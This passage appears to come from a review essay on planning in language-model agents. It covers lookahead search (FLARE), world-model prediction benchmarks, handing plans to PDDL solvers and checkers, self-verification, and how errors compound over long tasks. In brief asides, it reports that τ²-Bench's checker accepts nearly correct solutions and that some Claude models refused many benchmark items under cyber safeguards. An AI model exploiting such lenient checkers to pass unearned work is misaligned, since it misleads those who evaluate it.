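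The three GPT models did better when the thoughts came all at once at the start, and about as well or better when the thoughts contained nothing about the task. But every model failed almost completely when both examples showed a different chore from the one it had to do. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating similar examples rather than reasoning.

There is strong evidence that similar examples matter, but part of the collapse may have happened because models didn't know the commands they needed. The game's commands appeared mainly in the examples, so a model that had to heat something after seeing only examples of putting things down may not have known the command for heating. This can't explain the whole collapse, because GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do it with two, which used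 the same commands. The model had apparently not generalized from the examples even enough to repeat a procedure.

The claim that the content of thoughts doesn't matter is weaker. Claude 3 Opus did best with the standard prompt, but its number of successes fell by almost half when a stock phrase replaced the thoughts. Verma and colleagues also did not report a version without thoughts, the comparison Yao and colleagues had made. Both groups may have been right about the models they tested.

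These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) studied planners that write a plan for another model to carry out. Claude Sonnet 5 completed about 95% of ALFWorld tasks, while the smaller Qwen3-8B, given the same plans, completed only 44% to 68%, depending on the planner and the format. The benefit of a good plan is therefore limited by the model's ability to carry it out.

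### Plans from someone else

A plan might help because of its content, or because extra text in the prompt changes the model's behaviour. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, distinguished between these explanations with an experiment on *τ²-Bench*, which tests customer-service agents on conversations with simulated customers. Their main experiment used the benchmark's retail tasks, where an agent might have to check whether an order is eligible for a return, get the customer's confirmation, and then change the shop's records in the right sequence.

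One version of the agent received a prewritten plan for its task. The other received the same number of words from the shop's policy, in random order and under the same label. Zhang and colleagues matched runs by model, task and repetition, which gave 265 pairs across four models and 23 tasks. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. The shuffled text did not seem to hurt performance, since agents that received it did slightly better than agents with no added text.

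The gain varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, while Kimi 32k lost 1.5, and leaving either of the first two out of the average makes its interval include zero. Zhang and colleagues also treat the split by complexity as exploratory. Some of the recorded successes may actually be failures. *Veritas* (2026), which tests the checkers of agent benchmarks with nearly correct solutions, found that τ²-Bench's checker accepts at least one such solution on 33 tasks. But the same checker scored both versions of the agent, so this casts more doubt on the success rates than on the difference between them.

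More importantly, someone wrote these plans by hand in advance instead of having the agents make them. Zhang and colleagues have no record of what information that person had at the time. If the person had seen the correct solutions, part of the gain may come from leaked answers. Even if not, the experiment shows only that agents can use a plan, which is easier than producing one.

The study also tested the models with plans they wrote themselves before starting. Qwen Turbo did 17 points better with its own plans than with shuffled text, and about as well as with the prewritten plans. The other three models appeared to do worse with their own plans than with the prewritten ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

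*PSE* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Both models tested did better in all six domains when they had tools for the domain and descriptions of successful workflows. The paper suggests that these descriptions show the agent which operations matter and which depend on others, so it doesn't have to infer this from trial and error. If so, the scaffold contains some of the knowledge that planning requires, because somebody already knew how to do the job.

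### Checking the result afterwards

Zhang and colleagues also tested a verifier that decided whether to accept the result of each retail run. The verifier was the same model that had done the task. It received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not look at the shop's records. Even so, it rejected 83 of the 137 failed runs (61%), along with 16 of the 92 correct ones (17%), for less than one cent per run.

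The system still accepted 76 correct runs and 48 failed ones as complete, so nearly four in ten accepted results were wrong. In a small pilot on airline tasks, the verifier again caught 61% of failures but rejected 7 of the 17 correct runs. The verifier is a useful filter, but its approval is much weaker than the guarantee a sound plan checker gives.

A check at the end also comes too late to prevent damage, such as a refund on the wrong order. *SABER* (2025) instead adds safeguards around the steps that change records. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. The method also cleans up the context, so the safeguards may not account for the whole gain. To judge a refund before making it, an agent has to look ahead and predict its consequences.

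### Why the locally best action can lose

Two scaffolds from 2023 let language models look ahead. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps, rates the partial solutions they lead to, and can return to an earlier branch if the current one goes badly. In Reasoning via Planning, as the survey *World Models* (2026) describes it, the same language model proposes actions and predicts the state each would produce. The Monte Carlo tree search algorithm selects which branches to explore further.

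Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that long tasks need this kind of machinery, and that better step-by-step reasoning cannot replace it. They represent step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In each state *s*, the model gives every available action *a* a score û(*s*, *a*) for how good it looks now, and takes the action with the highest score. They then prove three propositions:

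1. Suppose the score prefers one action to another in some state. Then for any horizon of at least two steps and any M > 0, there is a deterministic environment where the greedy policy earns a total reward of 0 and the best policy earns at least M.
2. Beam search, which keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores, has the same weakness. For any B, there is an environment and a score for which it discards the only optimal plan after the first step and earns 0.
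3. There are environments where every policy based only on such scores earns 0, but a policy that simulates one step ahead, using the environment's true rules, earns the maximum.

In an invented example, a customer wants to exchange a shirt and a lamp from the same order, and the shop allows one exchange request per order. The agent knows which shirt the customer wants but not which colour of lamp. It could file the exchange for the shirt, which looks like immediate progress and scores 0.8, or ask about the lamp, which scores 0.2. Filing for the shirt alone uses up the only request, so the agent can't exchange the lamp and the task fails with a reward of 0. If the agent asks first, it can file one request for both items and earn a reward of 1.

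The greedy policy files the exchange and fails. An agent with lookahead simulates what could follow each choice and finds that the best continuation is worth 0 after filing and 1 after asking, so it asks. Beam search with B = 2 would keep both options at this step. But if the agent could also refund the lamp, which scores 0.5 and makes exchanging it impossible, beam search would keep the two bad options, filing and refunding, and discard asking.

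### How FLARE looks ahead

Wang and colleagues built a scaffold called FLARE to supply what they think greedy reasoning lacks. Before each action, the language model proposes a small set of feasible actions, and FLARE simulates what could follow them, by default up to three steps ahead. To decide which action to explore next, it picks the one with the largest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* √( log N(*s*) / (N(*s*, *a*) + 1) )

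Here Q is the average result of the simulations that took action *a* in state *s*, N(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited *s*, N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has tried *a* there, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. It tried one action eight times, with an average result of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.4. The formula gives about 1.11 for the first and 1.28 for the second, so FLARE explores the second action next, in case its two poor results were bad luck.

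The language model rates the simulated sequences against each other. FLARE passes each rating back to every action in the sequence, so a bad outcome at step three lowers the value of the first action. After enough simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, observes what happens, and starts the search again. It commits to only one action at a time because its ratings may be wrong, and the next observation may reveal the mistake.

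In most of the tests, the agent had to answer questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Wang and colleagues used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, each in two existing agent frameworks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three sets of questions.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
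|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

FLARE scored 11 to 12 points higher than choosing one step at a time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama with FLARE beat GPT-4o without it in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the other.

The researchers also set traps, first steps that looked good but led to poor results. The step-by-step agent chose them 56% of the time, beam search 72%, and FLARE 18%. When the researchers forced the correct first step, all the methods did equally well. This is good evidence that an early mistake that looked good at the time caused most of the difference between the methods on these tasks.

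FLARE also helped on ALFWorld, where ReAct alone succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding tree search and following the whole resulting plan raised this to 73.5%. FLARE, which replanned after every action, reached 77.8%.

### Is written reasoning greedy?

The mathematics is sound, but whether it applies to language models depends on the score û. A score for the next action can take the future into account. If û(*s*, *a*) equalled the best total reward obtainable after taking *a*, then choosing the action with the highest score would be optimal. In the exchange example, a model that has read the shop's rules can write, "Only one request is allowed, so I need the colour of the lamp first," and would then give the question a high score. The model still chooses one action at a time, but it looks ahead in the reasoning it writes before choosing.

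The propositions fix the score first and then choose an environment that defeats it. They therefore don't cover a model that reads the rules before it scores the actions, which can adapt its scores to the environment. The same construction works against limited lookahead, since an agent that simulates three steps doesn't reach a penalty that arrives on the tenth. In the third proposition, the agent with lookahead uses the true rules while the greedy agent has only its scores. Because the two agents have different information, the result does not show that an agent with the rules in its prompt has to simulate them in a separate program.

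None of the four models in the main experiments is a reasoning model. The paper's most relevant result comes from ALFWorld, where an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, almost the same as FLARE's 77.8%. Wang and colleagues credit this agent with partial lookahead, and so accept that training can teach a model to do some of what FLARE does by itself.

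Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the Floortile planning tasks also counts against the view that written reasoning must be greedy. A model that always took the step that looked best at the moment would probably have trapped its robots behind painted tiles much more often. Success rates can't show how much of this comes from search and how much from a learned sense of which positions are dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to read the model's written reasoning and check whether it considers alternatives, works out their consequences and rejects them because of those consequences.

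So FLARE's large gains probably apply mainly to models that rarely look ahead on their own. A reasoning model might still benefit from an outside search that keeps exact records of which branches it has tried, but the paper does not test that.

### When the model has to imagine the consequences

FLARE had an advantage in the database tests that many agents would not have. Its simulations could follow real links because it could look them up, and Wang and colleagues made sure that the part of the database it was given contained a path to the answer. An agent predicting the effect of issuing a refund often has no such record and must rely on what it already knows.

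*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term "language world model" for a language model that receives the history of the interaction and the agent's next action, and predicts the observation the environment will return. This task is harder than continuing a familiar kind of text because, as *From Word to World* (2025) points out, the true state of an environment contains more than its descriptions show. It is also a causal task, at the level Pearl calls intervention.

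*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 such predictions, in settings that included code, business software and games. It compared each prediction with the result of running the action in the real software or in a simulator. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6% correct, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. For 631 of the items, no model gave a correct prediction. Training specifically for the task did not seem to help much, as the two specialised world models scored 14.5% and 5.2%.

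The scores of several Claude models are misleadingly low because safeguards against cyber misuse blocked many requests, and Saban and colleagues counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% overall but refused 675 items. It got about 45% of the items it answered right, although these may have been easier or harder than the ones it refused.

The models did much worse when an action had side effects. If the action changed nothing and the model only had to predict what it would return, average success was 43.5%. If the action also changed something not named in it, success fell to 5.1%. For example, deleting a member's account from a library database might also cancel that member's reservations. An agent most needs lookahead for these consequences, because the obvious ones are already in the action's description.

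The problem may be less severe than the 5.1% suggests, however. Of the 977 items with unnamed changes, 945 were long artificial exercises in which the answer often depended on something near the beginning. Models may have failed these because they lost track of the history rather than because they did not understand the side effects. On the 952 items that combined unnamed changes with a relevant event more than 40 turns back, GPT-6 Astra still got 33.5% right, while the median for the other models was 2.2%. Scoring was also strict, since one wrong value made the whole prediction wrong.

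Errors matter more when the agent looks several steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the one before. If a model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a three-step sequence right 73% of the time. At 50% per step, the figure is 12.5%. The *World Models* survey reports that accuracy falls substantially as simulations get longer. Looking further ahead can therefore make a decision worse if the agent rejects a good action because of a wrongly predicted consequence.

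But lookahead can be useful even when its predictions are imperfect, because the agent only has to rank its options correctly. A simulation that gets a delivery date wrong may still show that filing the first exchange too early rules out the second. The same survey describes WebDreamer, a scaffold in which a language model predicts the result of each possible click before choosing one. It did substantially better on web tasks than agents that only reacted to the current page.

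Some agents can test an action instead of imagining its consequences. A coding agent can make a change in a copy of the program, run the tests and throw the copy away if they fail, so its lookahead uses what the program actually does. A customer-service agent usually can't try out a refund on a copy of the customer's account, so it has to rely on its own predictions or on rules that someone has written for it.

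## Handing the plan to a solver, a checker or code

If the rules of a task are known, the scaffold can use a program that applies them exactly to work out the effects of actions, so the model does not have to predict them. The model can translate the request into a classical planner's input language, propose plans for a checker to test, or write code that guides a planner's search.

### Translating the request for a planner

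*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a PDDL domain file written by a human expert and one example task in both English and PDDL. GPT-4 writes a PDDL task file from a new request. The planner Fast Downward uses both files to search for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan into English.

One of their tasks begins with a tower of five blocks, which from the bottom up are b1, b2, b4, b3 and b5. The user wants b1 on b2, b4 on b1, and b3 on b5. When GPT-4 wrote a plan directly, its fourth move put b2 on b5, which already had b3 on top. In the pipeline, it only has to describe the problem:

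```
(:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2) (on b3 b4)
       (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b4 b1) (on b3 b5)))
```

The planner's solution puts b5 on the table, b3 on b5, b4 on the table, b2 on the table, b1 on b2, and then b4 on b1. Each of these six moves takes two actions, so the plan has 12. No shorter plan exists, because b4 has to move twice and every other block at least once.

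Without the example in its prompt, GPT-4 made up a name for the empty arm and left out the fact that b1 was on the table. Such errors are easy to notice because a planner will normally reject an unknown name and will find no plan if the arm can never pick up b1. A reversed goal is more dangerous. If the file gave the goal as b5 on b3 instead of b3 on b5, the planner would find a valid plan of 14 actions, and a plan checker using the same file would accept it. The planner guarantees that the plan solves the problem in the file, but neither tool checks that the file describes the user's problem.

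GPT-4 alone found correct plans for 24 of 140 tasks from seven domains, while the pipeline found them for 97. Most of the pipeline's failures came from faulty task files. It solved none of the 20 Floortile tasks, where a file that leaves the tiles disconnected makes the task impossible.

### Proposing plans until one passes

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that translation is too small a role for a language model. In its design, the model proposes a complete plan and a set of critics tests it. "Hard" critics check correctness, as VAL does for PDDL plans. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style and can be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until a plan passes every hard critic or the limit on rounds is reached. Given GPT-4's faulty plan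 for the five blocks, VAL would report that b5 is not clear at the fourth move.

The hard critics make this system sound, since it returns only plans they approve. Completeness depends on the model, because the system can't return a plan that the model never proposes. With VAL as the critic, success reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. VAL was just as reliable there, but the model rarely proposed a plan that could pass its check.

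The critics can also rely on an inaccurate description of the world. VAL checks a plan against a domain file, and if a language model helped write that file, a human expert has to approve it first. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this extra work because it is needed once per domain rather than for every plan.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models use correct feedback. The models were given writing tasks with strict requirements, such as an exact word count, and could revise their text up to eight times. After every draft, a program listed all the remaining violations. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft. These were not planning tasks, but the results suggest that a sound checker is now nearly enough for the strongest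 models to solve a problem, at least when the feedback is this complete.

### Can the model check its own plans?

Having the model check its own answers would save the work of building an outside checker. Many researchers expected this to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the idea with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. The domains included Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

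| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names first error | Sound checker, up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Self-checking worsened results in every domain except plain Blocksworld. When tested separately as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with such a checker discards correct answers and continues until it ends with a wrong one.

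In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism. The scaffold repeated the question until the checker found a correct answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The results in three of the domains fit this conclusion. In Blocksworld, though, naming the first error gave 87% within 15 rounds, compared with 72% for 25 fresh attempts. Specific feedback therefore seems to help when the model is competent enough in the domain to use it.

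*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness outside planning. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89%. Huang, Chen and colleagues also explained that some earlier papers, including *Reflexion*, had reported large gains because their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop. This prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

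A later Google DeepMind paper, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), reported much better results from self-critique. Gemini 1.5 Pro went through its plan one action at a time, looking up each action's preconditions, checking whether they held, and writing out the resulting state. It then revised the plan until its own critique approved it, for up to ten rounds. With a majority vote among five critiques, success in Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Replacing the self-critique with a sound validator gave 91.5%. In Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised success from 22.3% to 37.8%.

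Most of the gain from self-critique came from the instructions in the prompt. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the prompt asked for an evaluation without the domain file or the instruction to verify each action, the gain shrank to between one and two points. So the method works by having the model carry out in text the procedure that VAL carries out in code. Planning suits this because the rules are written down, whereas a mathematics problem comes with no list of preconditions. The model still makes mistakes when it follows the procedure, most often by accepting a bad plan.

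Reasoning models already do some checking before they answer, which leaves less for a second pass to find. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models, on reading, arithmetic and causal inference. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right the first time, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

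change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) *r* − *a* *h*

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems at the first attempt. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 errors (27%) but spoiled 31 of its correct answers (2.5%), a net loss of four. A token limit cut many of its chains of reasoning short, so it might do better with a higher limit. A very accurate model gains from revising every answer only if revision spoils very few of its correct ones. Less accurate reasoning models can still benefit. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on the same problems.

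Some apparent self-correction only makes answers readable to the scoring program. In exploratory tests, *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that a second pass raised the scores of two frontier-scale models, Hy3 and Nemotron, by 8 and 9 points on school mathematics. The whole gain came from repairing unreadable answers. Accuracy did not change where both passes had produced a readable answer.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models and found that they corrected errors more often when the faulty text was labeled as tool output. Part of the difficulty of self-correction may therefore come from how models treat their own text, and a scaffold could reduce it by presenting a model's plan as someone else's. When a task has a PDDL file, however, VAL can check the plan by replaying it, so there is little reason to rely on the model's judgment.

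### Writing part of the planner

A model can also do its work before planning starts. A classical planner's search is guided by a heuristic, a function *h*(*s*) that estimates how many actions separate state *s* from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. Planners come with general heuristics for any PDDL domain. An expert can write a better one for a particular domain, but this takes time.

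Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, have a language model write the planner's heuristic. The prompt contains the domain file, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other domains, parts of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. The scaffold sends the same prompt 25 times and receives 25 Python functions. It tries each one on 99 training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most. The planner then uses that function for every new task in the domain without calling the model again.

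DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block that is not in its goal position and 2 for every block above it. For the five-block tower, this gives 9 for b1, 5 for b4 and 3 for b3, or 17 in total, although 12 actions are enough. But a good ranking matters more to the search than an exact number. Once b5 is on the table and the arm is holding b3, the estimate is 6 after stacking b3 on b5, 7 after putting it on the table and 11 after returning it to b4, so the search tries the right move first.

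The planner guarantees correctness because it builds plans only from legal actions and stops only at the goal. A poor heuristic can make the search too slow to finish, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan. As with LLM+P, the guarantee covers only the problem stated in the files.

The 720 test tasks were mostly much larger than the training tasks. With DeepSeek-R1's heuristics, a simple planner written in Python solved 373 of them, compared with 243 when it used a standard general heuristic. Fast Downward, a planner written in the much faster language C++, solved at most 324 with any of the six general heuristics tested. The leading method for learning heuristics solved 371. Generating all 200 of DeepSeek-R1's candidates, 25 for each of eight domains, cost about six dollars. In the Floortile domain, however, the chosen heuristic solved only 4 of 90 tasks, while the standard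 one solved 10.

The guarantee depends on which part of the program the model writes. Corrêa and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Katz and colleagues, in which the model writes the code that computes the result of each action and tests whether the goal has been reached. An error in this code can produce a plan that fails in reality, so a human has to help correct the code. However, ordinary code can describe problems that are awkward to express in PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses task descriptions written in Rust, and in many cases its model-written heuristics matched the best planners for numerical problems.

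### Leaving the whole translation to the model

LLM+P still needs an expert to write the domain file. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Their system turns an English description into a structured summary of the goals and constraints, and then into the PDDL domain and problem files. A planner attempts the problem and a validator reports errors in the files. An orchestrator language model then picks a specialised prompt to repair them, such as one for syntax or one for missing constraints, or writes a new prompt. After at most four rounds, the system translates the plan back into English.

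The table shows the success rates in per cent on four PlanBench tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Average | 27.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |

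The average for GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%, and for Gemini-2.5-flash from 74.7% to 89.7%.

One reason the gains differ so much is that some models had little room to improve. Zhang's formula applies here too, with the planning system in place of the second attempt. Fixing every one of Gemini-3-flash's failures would have added only 2.4 points, and making 2.5% of its correct answers wrong would have cancelled that gain. On difficult Sokoban puzzles, adding the planner lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 78% to 20% and Gemini-3-flash's from 76% to 68%, but raised GPT-5-mini's from about 13% to 34%.

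The model also has to be good enough to write the files. In Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, GPT-4o solved nothing with or without the planner, while Gemini-2.5-flash went from 5.2% to 53.3% with it. A planner therefore helps most when a model can state the rules correctly but can't yet search through their consequences.

GPT-5.4's 70-point gain needs caution, partly because the model alone scored 49 points below GPT-5-mini, which is older and smaller. It may have been answering with little written reasoning, in which case much of the gain came from replacing reasoning that the model could have done itself. The scoring was also imprecise, because GPT-5-mini judged the answers against a reference solution. When La Malfa and colleagues repeated the judging on the same GPT-5.4 outputs, scores on the PlanBench tasks moved by up to 10 points. Variation of that size cannot explain a 70-point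 gain, but it makes the differences for Gemini-3-flash meaningless.

In their trip-planning test, some models solved the wrong problem. The traveller must spend a set number of days in each city, and the benchmark counts a travel day towards both the departure and arrival cities. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only towards the departure city. A planner can then produce an itinerary that fits the model's version of the rule but that the benchmark marks as wrong. Better search would not help, because the planner and the validator use the same misread rule. GPT-5.4 may have made the same mistake, as it solved 5.3% of these tasks alone and 3.3% with the planner, while Gemini-3-flash solved about 98% either way.

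La Malfa and colleagues consider the benchmark's counting method ambiguous and sometimes unrealistic, which is a fair criticism. But a user's request can be just as ambiguous, and a scaffold can catch the mistake only by going back to the request or asking the user what they meant.

### Who did the planning?

In LLM+P, Liu and colleagues have the language model translate and a planner do the planning, because they consider language models good at translation but bad at planning. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing what actions do from arranging them into a plan, so a model may supply the knowledge and leave the arranging to a solver. They think much of the enthusiasm for agents comes from confusing acting with planning, since being able to call a tool doesn't guarantee that a series of calls will reach the goal.

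The opposing view is that choosing, writing and using a solver is itself a way of planning. We would say that a manager planned a factory's production even if she used scheduling software and could never have done the search by hand. La Malfa and colleagues use "planning" in this sense when they say that their system improves GPT-5.4's planning capabilities. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) presents a more direct challenge, reporting that models can beat human baselines on planning benchmarks with a suitable prompting method and no outside feedback.

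The manager deserves credit because she decided what to schedule, which constraints mattered and which tool to use. In LLM+P, humans made nearly all of these decisions. They chose the planner, wrote the rules and supplied a sample translation, so it is fair to say that the model only translated. In the later system, GPT-5.4 also wrote and repaired the action rules, although the use of a planner was already built into the scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 wrote heuristics and did not find the plans itself, but it did work out how to judge progress across a whole domain, which is an abstraction and part of what a planning expert knows. The case for crediting the model is strongest when an agent realises without being told that a problem needs search and writes the program itself, as GPT-6 Astra has done for unfamiliar games.

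If planning strictly means finding the sequence of actions, the solver does the planning. But Fast Downward can't read an English request, and GPT-4 alone could rarely solve the problems it translated, so getting from a request to a working plan took both. The model's contribution could be large, and it varied by model. With the same kind of planner, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-flash differed by 53 points in Childsnack.

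The causal knowledge still came from outside the model, as it did in the competition tasks. In LLM+P, an expert wrote it into the domain file, and in the PlanBench tasks, the prompt described what each action requires and changes. When nobody has written the rules down, the agent or a human must discover them before a planner can search for a plan.

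## Why long tasks fail, and what memory and decomposition repair

Even a reliable model with a correct plan will probably make a mistake over hundreds of steps. Scaffolds can help by keeping the model's context short and relevant, or by splitting the task into pieces for separate model calls. How much they help depends on why the agent fails. For example, notes can restore a fact the agent has lost, but they can't correct a misunderstanding of the task.

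### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *H* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability *p*<sup>*H*</sup>. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 69-step task about half the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

To find the length at which success falls to some chosen level *s*, we set *p*<sup>*H*</sup> = *s* and take logarithms:

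*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a short test, but it increases the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success from 69 steps to 693.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. In METR's 2025 measurements on software tasks, this horizon doubled about every seven months. If the formula held, halving the error rate per step every seven months would have been enough to produce that growth.

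A 50% horizon is much longer than the tasks one could safely hand over. If an agent has a horizon of eight hours and its errors are spread evenly over the work, then by the formula it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. Chen and colleagues also point out two disputes about the measure, over whether a task stays comparable across generations of models and whether the time humans take on a benchmark predicts how agents will do in messier work.

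The formula is only a rough guide, because agents can recover from errors. A coding agent that runs its tests may notice a mistake and undo it. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Errors also cluster in some tasks. An agent that never erred on half of its tasks and erred on 2% of the steps in the other half would still have an average error rate of 1%. But it would complete 57% of 100-step tasks, because its mistakes would fall on tasks it would often have failed anyway.

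Something like this seems to happen when agents build software. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. A second agent then ran 544 test plans on the finished products, an average of 32 per product. The strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans. If failures were independent, 52% of the products would work completely (0.98<sup>32</sup>), but the best result was 65%.

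Compounding also helps explain how fast these results are improving. Across three releases of one model family, the share of the benchmark's public products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%. With 32 independent test plans per product, an increase in the pass rate for each plan from about 90% to 98% would be enough to produce that change.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

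Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that isolated execution from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the dictionary held all the knowledge the model needed.

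Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

A run with many early errors may have many late ones simply because that run is hard. To rule this out, the researchers controlled the number of early errors directly, an intervention in Pearl's sense. They rewrote the record of the model's previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

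The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no errors, which suggests that a long context causes some harm by itself. Adding errors lowered their accuracy further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they also got worse as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

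Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on avoided self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result whatever the context looks like. They may also have avoided the problem because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each new turn afresh. Removing the history, which a scaffold can easily do, also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

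The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to one in about 540.

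These models are now more than a year old, and the task is easier than its length suggests because a model can add the numbers in any order. It can sum groups of them separately and combine the totals at the end, which most long tasks don't allow.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same distinction between planning and execution was central to an argument about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

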